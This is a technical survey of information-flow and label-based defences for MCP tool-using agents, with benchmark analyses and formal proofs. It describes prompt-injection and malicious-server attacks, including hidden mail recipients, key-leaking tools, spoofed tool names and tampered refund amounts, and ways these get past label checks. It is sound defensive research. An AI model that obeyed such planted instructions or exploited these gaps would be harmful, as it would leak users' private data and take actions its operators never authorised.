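The proposal SEP-1913 would add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP. According to a November 2025 summary quoted in the discussion of a companion proposal, *SEP-1862*, the annotations include fields that mark results as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and that record their origin. Each item in a set of search results could have its own annotation. Requests would carry annotations too, and propagation rules would keep sensitivity markers in place throughout a session. This is close to the label format that a runtime needs, but the server would still annotate its own results.

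A shared label format would still be useful. GitHub's server and Microsoft's client can exchange labels today because their developers worked together, and a standard would let other trusted parties do so without a private arrangement. A client could also combine an untrusted server's annotations with its own minimum label, as in the formula above.

SEP-1913 is not yet part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, first adopted in April 2026, lists it as a draft, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not list it among the July revision's changes. The interest group behind the charter is still discussing whether annotations on responses belong in the protocol, and it can only make recommendations. According to the Model Context Protocol guidelines, a draft must pass review and be accepted, and then needs specification text, a reference implementation and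 a conformance test to become final.

### Declared and actual behaviour

Several surveys show how far an operator can rely on what servers declare. Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined source code, as did Yao and colleagues. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted annotations on tools offered by remote servers in MCP's official registry. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) started randomly chosen packages and queried them, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) looked for faults in tool descriptions.

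| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Zhang and colleagues | 2,214 servers | 35% had at least one tool whose description did not match its code |
| Yao and colleagues | 1,000 repositories | an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step in the server |
| Trofimov and Novikov | 98,291 tools | annotations were widely used but gave only coarse hints about each call |
| *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* | 400 servers | 58.8% of tools had no safety annotations |
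| *From Docs to Descriptions* | 10,831 servers | 3,449 described parameters wrongly |

The rate of missing annotations depends on how the servers were chosen. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, it was 58.8% for randomly drawn servers and 41.5% for a hand-picked set. Only 48.8% of the randomly drawn servers completed the first exchange with a client, so the 58.8% is based on fewer than 200 working servers.

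Shi, Zhang and colleagues counted mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, whether or not the tool's author meant harm. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as a simple echo, but it also returned a secret key from the server's environment. A third was described as getting the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking. An attacker could have written any of these tools, but the operator is equally exposed if the author meant no harm.

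Existing security scanners missed most of the mismatches. Of 197 that people confirmed by hand, Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21, while the detector built for the study flagged 192. That comparison favours the new detector, because the researchers drew half their sample from tools it had already flagged. Applying the error rates from the manual check to all the tools with usable descriptions gives the new detector a detection rate of about 83%, instead of the 97% in the sample. Attackers could also test their servers against the detector before publishing them.

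The detector needs the source code, which operators of remote servers do not have to publish. For these servers, a survey can record what they declare and how they respond to test calls, but not what they do with the arguments.

### Changes after installation

According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. That decision applies to the version the user installed. The specification lets a server change its list of tools and recommends that it notify subscribed clients when it does. But a hostile author can ignore the recommendation, and a tool's code can change without the list changing.

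Suppose an operator reviews the first version of a mail server, finds nothing malicious and approves it. A later version adds the server author's address as a hidden recipient of every message, but the tool's name, description, annotations and results stay the same. When the agent sends a private report to Priya, the runtime checks that Priya is a permitted reader and allows the call. An approval dialog would also show only Priya's address. The server's author therefore gets a copy of the report even though the labels and the sink rule are correct.

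A server can also change what it declares. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes adversarial tests in which a server presented a harmless tool definition and then altered it before a later call. A client can detect this by storing the approved definitions and comparing them with each new list. This check would not detect the new mail server, because the tool definition is unchanged.

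### Labels assigned by the operator

The operator can label all output from an unvetted server as untrusted. The server's text then can't steer protected actions, and the runtime can ignore any integrity labels the server supplies. This doesn't protect the arguments the agent sends to the server, and it restricts the agent as much after a harmless response as after a malicious one.

A labelling gateway is more precise. It sits between the agent and the servers and assigns labels on the operator's behalf. Microsoft's open-source gateway requires a schema for each tool's results, a Python function that computes the labels, and a policy for calling the tool, which can be built-in. An agent with 40 tools therefore needs 40 schemas and 40 labelling functions, all of which become part of the trusted computing base. Microsoft has done this work for selected tools in its own Work IQ servers.

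Microsoft also suggests deriving policies from MCP's annotations, which takes much less work. For example, a runtime could allow every call to a tool annotated as read-only and closed to the outside world. But the server's author writes those annotations, so this would let a stranger choose the policy and, by setting two hints, receive private arguments without any check.

GitHub's gateway divides the work differently. As GitHub Next explains, its guards attach sets of tags to data, and a generic reference monitor compares the sets without knowing what the tags mean. Adding a new source such as Jira, a tool for tracking work, requires a new guard but no change to the monitor. Here, integrity tags are endorsements, so more tags mean more trust. With secrecy tags $S$ and integrity tags $I$, the agent may read an item if

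$$S_{\text{item}} \subseteq S_{\text{agent}} \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{agent}} \subseteq I_{\text{item}}$$

Both conditions are reversed for writing. FIDES lets the context's label rise when the agent reads untrusted text, but GitHub's gateway withholds an item that lacks the required endorsements. The gateway enforces only integrity so far. It tracks secrecy but does not stop an agent from passing private data to a server.

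Moving the labelling into a gateway helps only if the gateway gets its information from a trustworthy source. GitHub's guard bases its labels on the call's arguments and on metadata in the response, such as the author's relationship to the repository. This is sound when the metadata comes from GitHub. If an untrusted server relayed the same issues and reported every author as an owner, the guard would approve them all, and the server would effectively be setting the labels again.

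Microsoft's example policy for Teams has a similar dependence, because it gets the channel's member list from the Teams server. A hostile server could omit a member who isn't allowed to read the message. The dependence is reasonable for Teams because Microsoft runs the server, but an operator who copied the policy for another vendor's chat server would be trusting that vendor to report channel members correctly.

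The gateway must also identify the server it is communicating with. *From Docs to Descriptions* found repeated tool names in 73% of the servers it studied. If a gateway looked up its labelling functions by tool name alone, a hostile server could offer its own `read_issue` and receive the labels meant for GitHub's. The Model Context Protocol recommends adding a server identifier to each name, but warns that the name a server reports for itself may not be unique. The gateway should therefore use an identifier the operator assigned to the connection.

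### Attestation and signatures

Metere's system, mcp-attested, admits only servers that someone has vouched for. It is part of Enclawed, a security-focused platform for agents. A server publishes a small signed document that states its identity, its version and its clearance, which is the highest sensitivity of data it may handle. Before using the server, the client checks that the signature is valid, that the signing key is on the operator's list, and that the signer has authority to grant this clearance. The server's clearance $s$ must also be at least the level $r$ that the operator requires for the connection:

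$$\text{rank}(s) \ge \text{rank}(r)$$

For each admitted server, the operator lists the tools the agent may use, and the client refuses every other call before sending anything. With Google's Gmail server, for example, the agent may search messages and create drafts, but it cannot use a tool for deleting the mailbox, even if the server offers one.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names intended to get past the list, and the client refused them all. It also rejected 14,378 forged documents. Both results are expected, because the client requires an exact match and the model did not have a signing key. They are good evidence that the check works as designed. The experiments did not test whether an admitted server is honest, and Metere states that mcp-attested cannot by itself stop a malicious server from misusing its permitted tools.

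*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing individual messages and tool definitions as well. This would prevent others from altering a result in transit or impersonating the server. But a valid signature shows only that a key holder signed a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If a hostile server author labels a planted instruction "trusted" and signs both, the client receives a false label with a valid signature.

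The value of a signed clearance depends on who signed it and what they checked. A clearance from an auditor who inspected the vendor's data handling is evidence that the vendor can keep data confidential, while one the vendor signed for itself is a promise to do so. In Metere's Gmail example, Google publishes no clearance, so a signed connector from Enclawed takes its place. That signature records Enclawed's decision to use Google's server and doesn't commit Google to anything.

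The clearance is also a single level for the whole server. mcp-attested does not inspect the content of each call, so the runtime still needs a sink rule that compares the labels on the arguments with what the server may receive.

### Pinned versions

Pinning a version means installing one exact release and refusing automatic updates, so an operator who reviews that release keeps running the reviewed code. Pinning would have stopped the altered mail server if the operator had also pinned the libraries it uses and reviewed each new version before upgrading. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset with 9,200 server declarations from projects' configuration files, leaves the question of how often developers pin versions to future research.

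An operator who pins a server to an old release also keeps any vulnerabilities in that release. For example, anyone who pinned the MCP project's Git server to a release from before the December 2025 fix would still have the argument injection bug.

The operator can pin the definitions of a remote server's tools, but not their code. The signed document in mcp-attested includes a version number, but the client cannot check that the vendor's machine runs that version.

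| Reply | Data from the server | Arguments sent to it | Labels it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| label everything untrusted | cannot steer protected actions, but may be false | not covered | integrity labels ignored |
| labelling gateway | gets more precise labels | covered only by rules on outgoing calls | replaced, if the facts come from elsewhere |
| attested admission | has a known origin | a signer vouches for the server | have a known author |
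| pinned local version | comes from reviewed code | handled by reviewed code | written by reviewed code |

### Private arguments

None of these measures controls what a remote server does with an argument after receiving it, so the permitted-flow rule has to count the vendor as a recipient.

Suppose Alex wants to translate Priya's sales preview with a vendor's translation tool. Only Alex and Priya may read the preview, so the runtime blocks the call. Alex can approve the call, but this declassifies the preview and gives the vendor the sales figures. The runtime can label the translation correctly and keep it from Marco, but it cannot stop the vendor from showing him the original.

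An operator who does not trust the vendor can remove the figures before sending the text, or run a pinned translation tool in a container without network access. If the tool runs in a container, the runtime must compute the translation's label so that the tool cannot mark the translation public.

An unvetted server is much less dangerous if it receives only public data. The triage agent can ask `search_docs` about a public library before reading anything private, and the runtime can label the answer untrusted. A hostile server author then sees only a public question and can return a wrong answer, but cannot use that answer to make the agent change a file.

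## What benchmark results show about the trusted parts

An operator who cannot inspect every tool and label may look at test results instead. Designers of label-enforcing runtimes report that almost no attacks succeed in their tests. These results are evidence for the trusted parts only if a fault in those parts would have let more attacks succeed. In several published tests, removing every label check hardly changed the results.

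### AgentDojo

Most of the scores come from AgentDojo, which simulates four applications: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank account and Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment. Each attack has its own goal, such as sending the user's money to the attacker, and the benchmark plants the attack's text in data that the agent's tools return. Evaluators pair every user task with every attack in the same application, so the banking application, with 16 tasks and 9 attacks, has 144 pairs. After each run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

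AgentDojo has no labels or sink rules, so whoever tests a runtime on it has to write them. Costa and colleagues wrote the sink rules and marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses it. This is a fair way to compare planners, but it guarantees that the labels are right for every attack in the test. The simulated tools have no hidden side effects, and for RANDORI, Garby and colleagues rewrote all eleven banking tools as functions in their own language. The premises about contracts, source labels and sink rules therefore hold by construction.

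Labels chosen this way can be wrong outside the benchmark. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The FIDES planner judged a transaction by its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. Amounts were labeled trusted because no attack in AgentDojo tampers with them, so the runtime allowed the change. In a real bank, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so they might be able to trigger a password change.

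The rules also affect what counts as a successful attack. With policy checks on, AgentDojo's scoring functions reported three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and discounted all three. The kinds of case they discounted included actions that the policy permits, such as some Slack messages without web addresses. Discounting permitted actions is reasonable when testing whether the runtime enforces its policy, but the resulting score cannot show whether the policy permits too much.

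### Scores with and without label checks

Two of the systems with near-perfect scores, TypeGuard and TACIT, check the agent's code with a type system before running it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) describe TypeGuard under its new name, ELBA, in *Language-Based Agent Control*. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe TACIT in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. Each range in the table covers the models tested or, for FIDES, the four applications.

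| System and test | Successful attacks, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all applications | 0 | 21 | 41–59% | 50–65% |
| CaMeL, banking | 0 of 588 | 5 of 622 | 18 of 48 | 32–34 of 48 |
| RANDORI, banking | 2 of 1,296 | always on | 31–36 of 48 | always on |
| ELBA, Slack | 0 of 1,260 | 0 of 1,260 | 8–10 of 21 | 14–18 of 21 |
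| CaMeL, Slack | 0 of 1,260 | 0 of 1,260 | 4–6 of 21 | 13–17 of 21 |
| TACIT, all applications | 1 of 1,926 | – | – | – |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. The banking figures for CaMeL exclude attacked runs that did not finish. Garby and colleagues say TACIT's one failure was a scoring error, because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the scoring function wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

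CaMeL's banking result is the most useful for judging the benchmark. With its checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack, even though its interpreter has the string-formatting, untaken-branch and retry flaws that Garby and colleagues found. A system can therefore score perfectly with at least three known faults in its trusted computing base. Turning the checks off, which amounts to deleting every sink rule, lowered the share of attacks resisted only from 100% to 99.2%, so the effect of a single wrong label would be much harder to notice.

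The task columns matter too, because a runtime that refused every call would also stop every attack. CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed. RANDORI did about as well as CaMeL did without its checks, partly because RANDORI's planner can endorse untrusted data.

### Architecture, enforcement and the model's own resistance

Garby and colleagues divide the 144 banking pairs into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file read that the plan would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. Planning in advance generally defeats these attacks without labels. The exceptions were the two runs described earlier, in which CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could select any tool. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only steps in the plan, so the labels should matter.

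Even these 47 pairs are a weak test of the labels, because CaMeL resisted the attack in 279 of 282 runs with its checks off, most likely because the quarantined model usually ignored the planted text. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL without checks resisted the attack in all 141 runs, while RANDORI, whose label propagation is proved correct, resisted it in 139. RANDORI failed twice because it endorsed a file that the user had told it to follow.

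The sample is also small. Garby and colleagues calculate that a perfect result on 47 pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, and this figure assumes that future attacks resemble those in the benchmark.

ELBA and TACIT let the agent write new code after it has read untrusted data, so they lack the protection of a fixed plan. Garby and colleagues therefore count every pair as a test of enforcement for these two systems. But in Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests, all four models resisted every attack even with the policies off, so the perfect score with policies on doesn't show that the policies stopped any attacks.

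AgentDojo was a better test of enforcement when models were more vulnerable to its attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against Costa and colleagues' plain agent loop, and none did once they turned on the policy checks. Newer models mostly resist the same attacks on their own, so the checks have few left to block.

### Making the model obey the attacker

Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case rather than rely on the models' resistance to attacks, because OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. In ELBA, subagents read all the data. Whenever a subagent's input contained the marker that opens an AgentDojo attack, the modified code removed the real task and gave the subagent only the input, so the attacker's text became its instructions.

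Each model ran the 105 Slack pairs seven times, for 735 runs. With the policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with every model. With the policies off, it resisted between 425 and 621, depending on the model. This is much better evidence that the checks work, because here many attacks succeed without them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 to 294–351.

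However, the test makes only the model misbehave. The researchers supplied the labels and rules, and none of the tools were malicious. The researchers also had to decide what counted as an attack. AgentDojo counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies on as successful attacks, all because the agent opened a web address that the attacker had named. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs and found no violation, because their policies allow such a visit if it reveals nothing sensitive.

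Odersky and colleagues came closer to testing a missing label. Their agents worked on a software project with a folder of secrets. In one mode, TACIT wrapped each secret in a type that keeps it out of the agent's output, and in the other the secrets were ordinary text. The researchers tested each model on 120 combinations of a user task and a planted attack, plus 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext.

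Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model leaked anything. Both of Sonnet's leaks came from the user's requests. Sonnet scored 100% on the 120 planted attacks with and without the wrapper, so that score would have been the same even if every secret had lost its label.

### Attacks on the task itself

AgentDojo tests attacks meant to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead tests attacks that corrupt the task the agent is already doing. In one of its 90 cases, the agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The refund claimed in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99, but the platform's order record authorises only $899.99. The agent's task already requires it to read the evidence and issue a refund, so the attack needs no unusual tool call.

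The researchers tested seven defences with five models. For CaMeL, they labelled each field of every tool result and wrote policies requiring values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. They assumed the runtime and the tool code were trustworthy. The table compares CaMeL with DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious text, and with Progent, which enforces rules that a language model writes for each task.

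| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| DRIFT's filter | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

CaMeL has by far the lowest attack rate, but it also completes very few tasks. As a rough check, suppose that attacks became rarer only in proportion to completed tasks. The attack rate would then be

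$$17.0\% \times \frac{13.3}{95.3} \approx 2.4\%$$

Most of the fall from 17.0% to 1.3% could therefore come from the agent rarely getting far enough to do harm. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result describes their own adaptation of CaMeL, so better labels and policies might let the agent complete more tasks.

Progent can fail to block an attack when its rules don't check what the attack changes. The tampered refund uses the right tool, and the agent has to find the amount while it works, so a rule written beforehand often allows the call. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined with two of the models, Progent blocked 8 of 116 harmful calls.

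In the refund case, the buyer is the right source for why they want a refund, but not for how much the platform owes them. A single integrity label on the buyer's statement cannot express both, because the right label depends on the decision the agent is making. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases for, among other things, whether the user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker, and they disagreed on 17.

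### Planting faults in the trusted parts

To find out whether a test can detect faults in the trusted parts, a tester has to introduce some deliberately, which is called fault injection. For example, the tester could mark one untrusted source as trusted and rerun the attacks. If none succeeds, the attacks cannot detect that wrong label, and a good score is no evidence that the label is right. If the tester plants $m$ faults one at a time and the attacks expose $d$ of them, $d/m$ measures the test's sensitivity.

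The model should obey the attacker during these runs, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, or its resistance will hide the faults. The attacks also need to target the faulty part. An attack that attempts a bank transfer won't reveal that a search tool forwards its queries to an outside company.

Planted faults can also show how much damage the rest of the system prevents. For the triage agent, a tester might try the following.

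| Planted fault | Result to hope for |
|---|---|
| `read_issue` marks strangers' text as trusted | `post_comment` still refuses private data |
| a tool returns a missing or malformed label | the runtime blocks any sink whose rule needs that label |
| `read_file` tries to contact an outside server | its container refuses the connection |
| a tool returns a value of the wrong type or an enormous text | the interpreter stops safely or keeps the strict label |
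| somebody registers a sink without a rule | the runtime refuses to start |

Parts of such a test already exist. Odersky and colleagues removed the protection from secrets, and Metere used forged server documents to test how one admission check handles bad input. Kravchenko and colleagues' FIDES policy was missing a rule, which in effect injected a fault by accident. Each experiment covers one kind of fault, and the systems differ, so the experiments' combined results don't measure any single runtime.

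More realistic tools would also help. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a real command line inside a container, with 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios. The planted text can be in file names, configuration files, archives or a program's output. Nguyen and colleagues used it to test guard models and hardened prompts. To run a label-enforcing runtime on it, somebody would have to write contracts and labels for ordinary programs such as Git and package managers, which are much harder to describe than AgentDojo's simulated tools. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded across 19 models, so a wrong label would be more likely to affect the score.

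## Making the trusted part smaller or proving it correct

Because tests can miss faults in the trusted parts, some designers try to reduce how much an operator must trust by proving the interpreter correct, reusing an established programming language, or separating a small monitor from the code that interprets the data. Each strategy removes something from the trusted computing base but adds something else.

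| Strategy | Removes | Adds | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| prove the interpreter correct | errors in how the interpreter carries labels | a proof checker, its compiler and the wording of the theorem | source labels, sink rules, outside tools, endorsements |
| reuse an established language | the custom interpreter | a large compiler, its runtime and a security library | source labels, sink rules, outside tools |
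| keep the monitor small | the code that interprets the data | a barrier that confines that code | the monitor, source labels, sink rules, approvals |

### A verified interpreter

In LLMbda, the small language for agents described earlier, every value carries a label. Garby and colleagues wrote the language's definition, interpreter and proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

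Their main theorem is probabilistic noninterference, as defined earlier. Data hidden from an observer cannot change how likely that observer is to see each outcome, except through runs that don't finish. The property is called termination-insensitive because of this exception, which includes runs that the runtime blocks.

Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the observer's probabilities from two starting states that differ only in hidden data. The definition requires a third set $\omega$ that is at least as large as both. Garby and colleagues get it from a second, artificial way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see and substitutes an empty record. Suppose a program summarises a private file in a separate conversation and then comments on a public issue. The artificial version leaves out the summary and posts the same comment. If $\omega_0$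 and $\omega_1$ are the probabilities under this version, then

$$\mu_0 \le \omega_0 = \omega_1 \ge \mu_1$$

The inequalities hold because a skipped computation cannot get stuck, so visible outcomes can only become more likely. The equality holds because the artificial version never uses the hidden data. Lean checks the proof for all 76 of its rules, which would be tedious and error-prone to check by hand.

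Endorsement weakens integrity but cannot make a secret public. This follows from a more general theorem about labels that split into two independent halves, only one of which programs may relax. The main theorem still holds for any observer who ignores the relaxed half, whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies. The proof works for any such split, so swapping the halves gives a matching result for declassification, which would weaken confidentiality but leave integrity intact.

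The theorems assume nothing about the parser that turns the model's replies into code. A reply runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, so hostile text cannot gain trust by exploiting a parsing bug. The guarantee holds even if a fully compromised model wrote the plan, as long as the plan contains no endorsements.

The trusted part still includes Lean's proof checker, three standard axioms, and the compiler and runtime that execute the interpreter. It also includes the code that calls the language model, which formats the conversation, sends it over the network and returns the reply. The proofs treat this code as an arbitrary function, so a bug there could send the conversation to the wrong server without contradicting any theorem. Even when this code works, the model's provider receives every private prompt, and the theorem does not count the provider as an observer.

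Another limitation Garby and colleagues list is that they model tools and data sources inside the program. For the triage agent, `read_issue` would be a function that looks up an issue in a record. A deployed agent needs more code to contact GitHub, label the data it returns and post the comments, and the theorem doesn't cover that code. The developer must also label the sources correctly and write the checks at the sinks.

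### Borrowing a compiler

In TACIT and ELBA, the agent writes programs in Scala or Haskell, and the compiler rejects unsafe ones before they run, so neither system needs a custom interpreter.

In TACIT, a program can open a file or contact a server only if it holds a capability, an ordinary value that grants this access. Scala 3 has a feature called capture checking, which records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that uses none is pure, meaning that it can compute a result but cannot affect anything outside itself. TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified` and lets only pure functions work on the contents. Code for the triage agent might look like this:

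```scala
val keys = readClassified("secrets.txt")
keys.map(text => text.length)             // accepted
keys.map(text => postComment(42, text))   // rejected
```

Computing the length needs no capability, and the result is also wrapped, so it stays secret. Posting a comment needs network access, so the compiler rejects the program. The agent can still summarise a secret document by passing it to a separate, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. The cloud model that runs the agent never receives the plain text, so TACIT's guarantee, unlike LLMbda's theorem, covers keeping secrets from that model's provider.

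The agent must write in a restricted form of Scala called safe mode, which excludes unchecked type conversions and reflection, the feature that made the smolagents interpreter so hard to confine. Odersky and colleagues say they trust the compiler, the runtime that executes the code, a library of about 1,000 lines that controls access to files and networks, and the separate model if there is one. Developers can also mark a module as safe when the compiler cannot verify it, which adds it to the trusted part. The paper's example is a cache of earlier results. If the developer has misjudged the cache, agent code that uses it can leak data and still compile. Once the agent starts an external program such as Git, the only protection is the list of permitted commands.

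TACIT has a larger gap on integrity, because it doesn't label untrusted data. Odersky and colleagues accept that hostile text may influence the agent, and they prevent only actions that exceed the agent's capabilities. If the triage agent may write to the repository, a stranger can file an issue that persuades it to change a build script, and the agent's program will still compile. FIDES would block this call because the context is untrusted. TACIT's developers could add such a check to the library, but it would happen at run time, and they would have to write it correctly.

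ELBA is an implementation of what Zhou and colleagues call language-based agent control. It relies on Haskell, where a function's type shows what effects the function can have. If a developer asks the model for a program of type `Int`, the program can calculate a number but cannot read a file or send a message. Developers can also define types that only their own library can create. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified form, the library offers two functions:

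```haskell
fetchEntry  :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Entry)
appendEntry :: Trusted Entry -> BibIO ()
```

The agent can sort and filter entries, but it cannot make a `Trusted Entry`, so an invented reference never reaches the file. The type is an integrity label that only one function assigns.

For full information-flow control, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO keeps a current label that rises as the program reads data, much like the context label in FIDES, and stops the program at run time if it tries to write somewhere the label forbids. A program can keep its own label unchanged by reading untrusted data in a separate computation that returns a sealed result. Haskell's types prevent agent code from bypassing LIO, because the ordinary file and network functions have a type that ELBA does not accept.

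Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents to a typed language preserves whatever its type system guarantees. They replace each request to the model with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the program the model returns, and runs it. The resulting program has the same type and makes the same tool calls as the original but uses no agent-specific features, so the language's existing guarantee applies. Because the returned program may query the model again, the proof uses induction on the permitted depth of nested queries.

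This is a proof on paper, and it requires the whole agent, including its retry loop, to be written in the typed language. That would prevent the kind of leak found in CaMeL's outer loop. The tools can still run outside it. In the AgentDojo experiments, they ran in Python and exchanged messages with the Haskell program.

### Size against scrutiny

Both systems replace a few thousand lines of new interpreter with a compiler many times larger. This is worse by Anderson's standard, which calls for a monitor small enough to analyse completely. The argument for the replacement is that people have already found many of the bugs. Programmers have relied on Haskell's compiler for decades, and researchers have studied LIO and published proofs about it since 2011. Few people have examined CaMeL's interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found serious flaws when they did.

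Some parts of a compiler get less scrutiny than others, though. Most Scala programmers never use capture checking, an experimental feature that they have to switch on. According to *What's in the Box* (2025), the capture checker runs after the ordinary type checker, as a second pass over the program. The code that confines a TACIT agent is therefore largely separate from the code that Scala's users exercise every day. Machine-checked proofs show that the basic type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet shown that safe mode provides all its stated guarantees. The proofs also cover only the type system on paper, and the compiler may implement it incorrectly.

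Ordinary use of a compiler also mostly reveals bugs that programmers hit by accident. A programmer who finds a strange program that defeats the type checker can report it and write something else. But TACIT and ELBA let the model write code after it has read untrusted data, so an attacker who knows of such a program can use that data to ask the model to write it. An operator who relies on an existing compiler to enforce labels should track its security and soundness bugs, and also run the agent in a sandbox. For now, Haskell with LIO has the better-tested foundation, but TACIT has the advantage of catching most violations before any code runs.

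### Monitors that do not interpret the data

HiStar, a research operating system from 2006, kept its trusted part small by having the kernel track labels without interpreting the data. The kernel labels a few basic kinds of object, such as threads and segments of memory, and checks every flow between them. An untrusted library provides most of the system's Unix-like behavior, including files and processes. HiStar also has no all-powerful administrator account.

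The HiStar paper uses a virus scanner as an example. A scanner has to read every private file, including hostile ones, so an attacker has a good chance of hijacking it. On HiStar, a hijacked scanner can report that an infected file is clean, but it can't send the files to anyone, because the kernel blocks that flow. The quarantined model in an agent also reads private and hostile data, and if hijacked, it can return a false answer but can't send the data out.

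Odersky and colleagues cite systems that control access with capabilities: Hydra, an operating system from the 1970s; Fuchsia, Google's operating system; and CHERI, a processor design. In these systems, the kernel or the hardware prevents a program from forging a capability, so the protection doesn't depend on the program's language or on a compiler. However, it cannot express TACIT's rule that a particular function must be pure.

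For the triage agent, a monitor of this kind could keep all text in a store and give the planner only handles, or names, for it. Its central check would be short:

```python
def may_run(tool, context_label, handles):
    data_label = context_label
    for h in handles:
        data_label = join(data_label, label_of[h])
    return rule_for[tool](context_label, data_label)
```

This code never opens an issue or parses a reply. A person could read all of it, and a short proof could cover it. GitHub's gateway already divides work similarly, with guards that interpret the data and a monitor that only compares tags. Like the outside monitor for a sandboxed interpreter, it has to hold the GitHub credentials, so the operator has to trust the container or kernel that isolates it from the agent.

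*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's long-term memory. The planner can use the memory only through a small, fixed set of operations. The planner receives untrusted content as a handle until a user or a verifying model confirms the exact text at a gate. Because the monitor controls what the planner receives, it does not need to track the planner's reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. By the first, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that somebody confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same starting state, user input and random choices but different untrusted content:

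$$\text{DT}(\rho_1) = \text{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Beh}(\rho_1) = \text{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

DT is everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is everything the planner did. In words, untrusted content can influence the planner only through what the gate displays. Lean checks both theorems for a single user's memory. They assume that the source labels are right, that nothing alters stored data and that the gate displays it faithfully.

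The small interface moves the difficulty to the gate. A confirmation covers a value and a tool, but not what the value is for. If a user confirms "500" as an invoice number for a payment tool, the agent can later use it as an amount. People are also unreliable at gates. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let most dangerous commands through.

CaMeL's interpreter gets precise labels by executing every operation itself, but this also makes it large enough to contain mistakes. A monitor that does not interpret data loses that precision. HiStar lets small trusted programs relax labels where necessary.

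### From a proved model to a running program

A proof protects users only if the program they run behaves like the model in the proof. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) used Rocq, another proof checker, to prove properties of a mathematical model of a runtime built by the company Mashin. The runtime checks whether an agent's actions are permitted before carrying them out. The production version is written in Elixir, an ordinary programming language, and McCann lists its faithfulness to the model among the trusted assumptions.

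To test that assumption, McCann wrote a specification of the permission rules in Rocq and copied it by hand into a 148-line reference program. Testing software then generated random sequences of actions and compared the reference program's decisions with the real runtime's. The 188th input exposed a bug in the runtime's permission handling that the existing tests had missed. After the fix, the runtime's decisions matched the reference program's on more than 70,000 inputs.

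These inputs tested seven properties, with 10,000 inputs each. If a property failed on a fraction $p$ of random inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

The tests therefore make it unlikely that any one property fails on more than about one random input in 3,000. This is good evidence against common bugs, but much weaker evidence of security against an attacker, who can search for a rare input that fails.

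McCann narrows the gap further by having Rocq generate code for the component that makes permission decisions, so that the runtime executes the proved logic instead of a copy. The Elixir code around it still has to call this component before every action. McCann compares the method to the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but seL4's developers also proved that the kernel's C code implements its specification.

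Garby and colleagues avoid most of the gap because their theorems are about the interpreter they run. To connect the interpreter to their definition of noninterference, they treat the model as a list of random answers, and the interpreter reads the next answer whenever the program queries the model. They prove that if the list is filled at random, the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability that the mathematical definition assigns to it.

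In the paper's example, a program has the model flip a coin twice, with probability 0.3 of heads each time, and keeps only the number of heads. The definition gives probabilities of 0.49 for no heads, 0.42 for one and 0.09 for two. Running the interpreter with random books gives the same probabilities, and the theorem guarantees this agreement for every program in the language.

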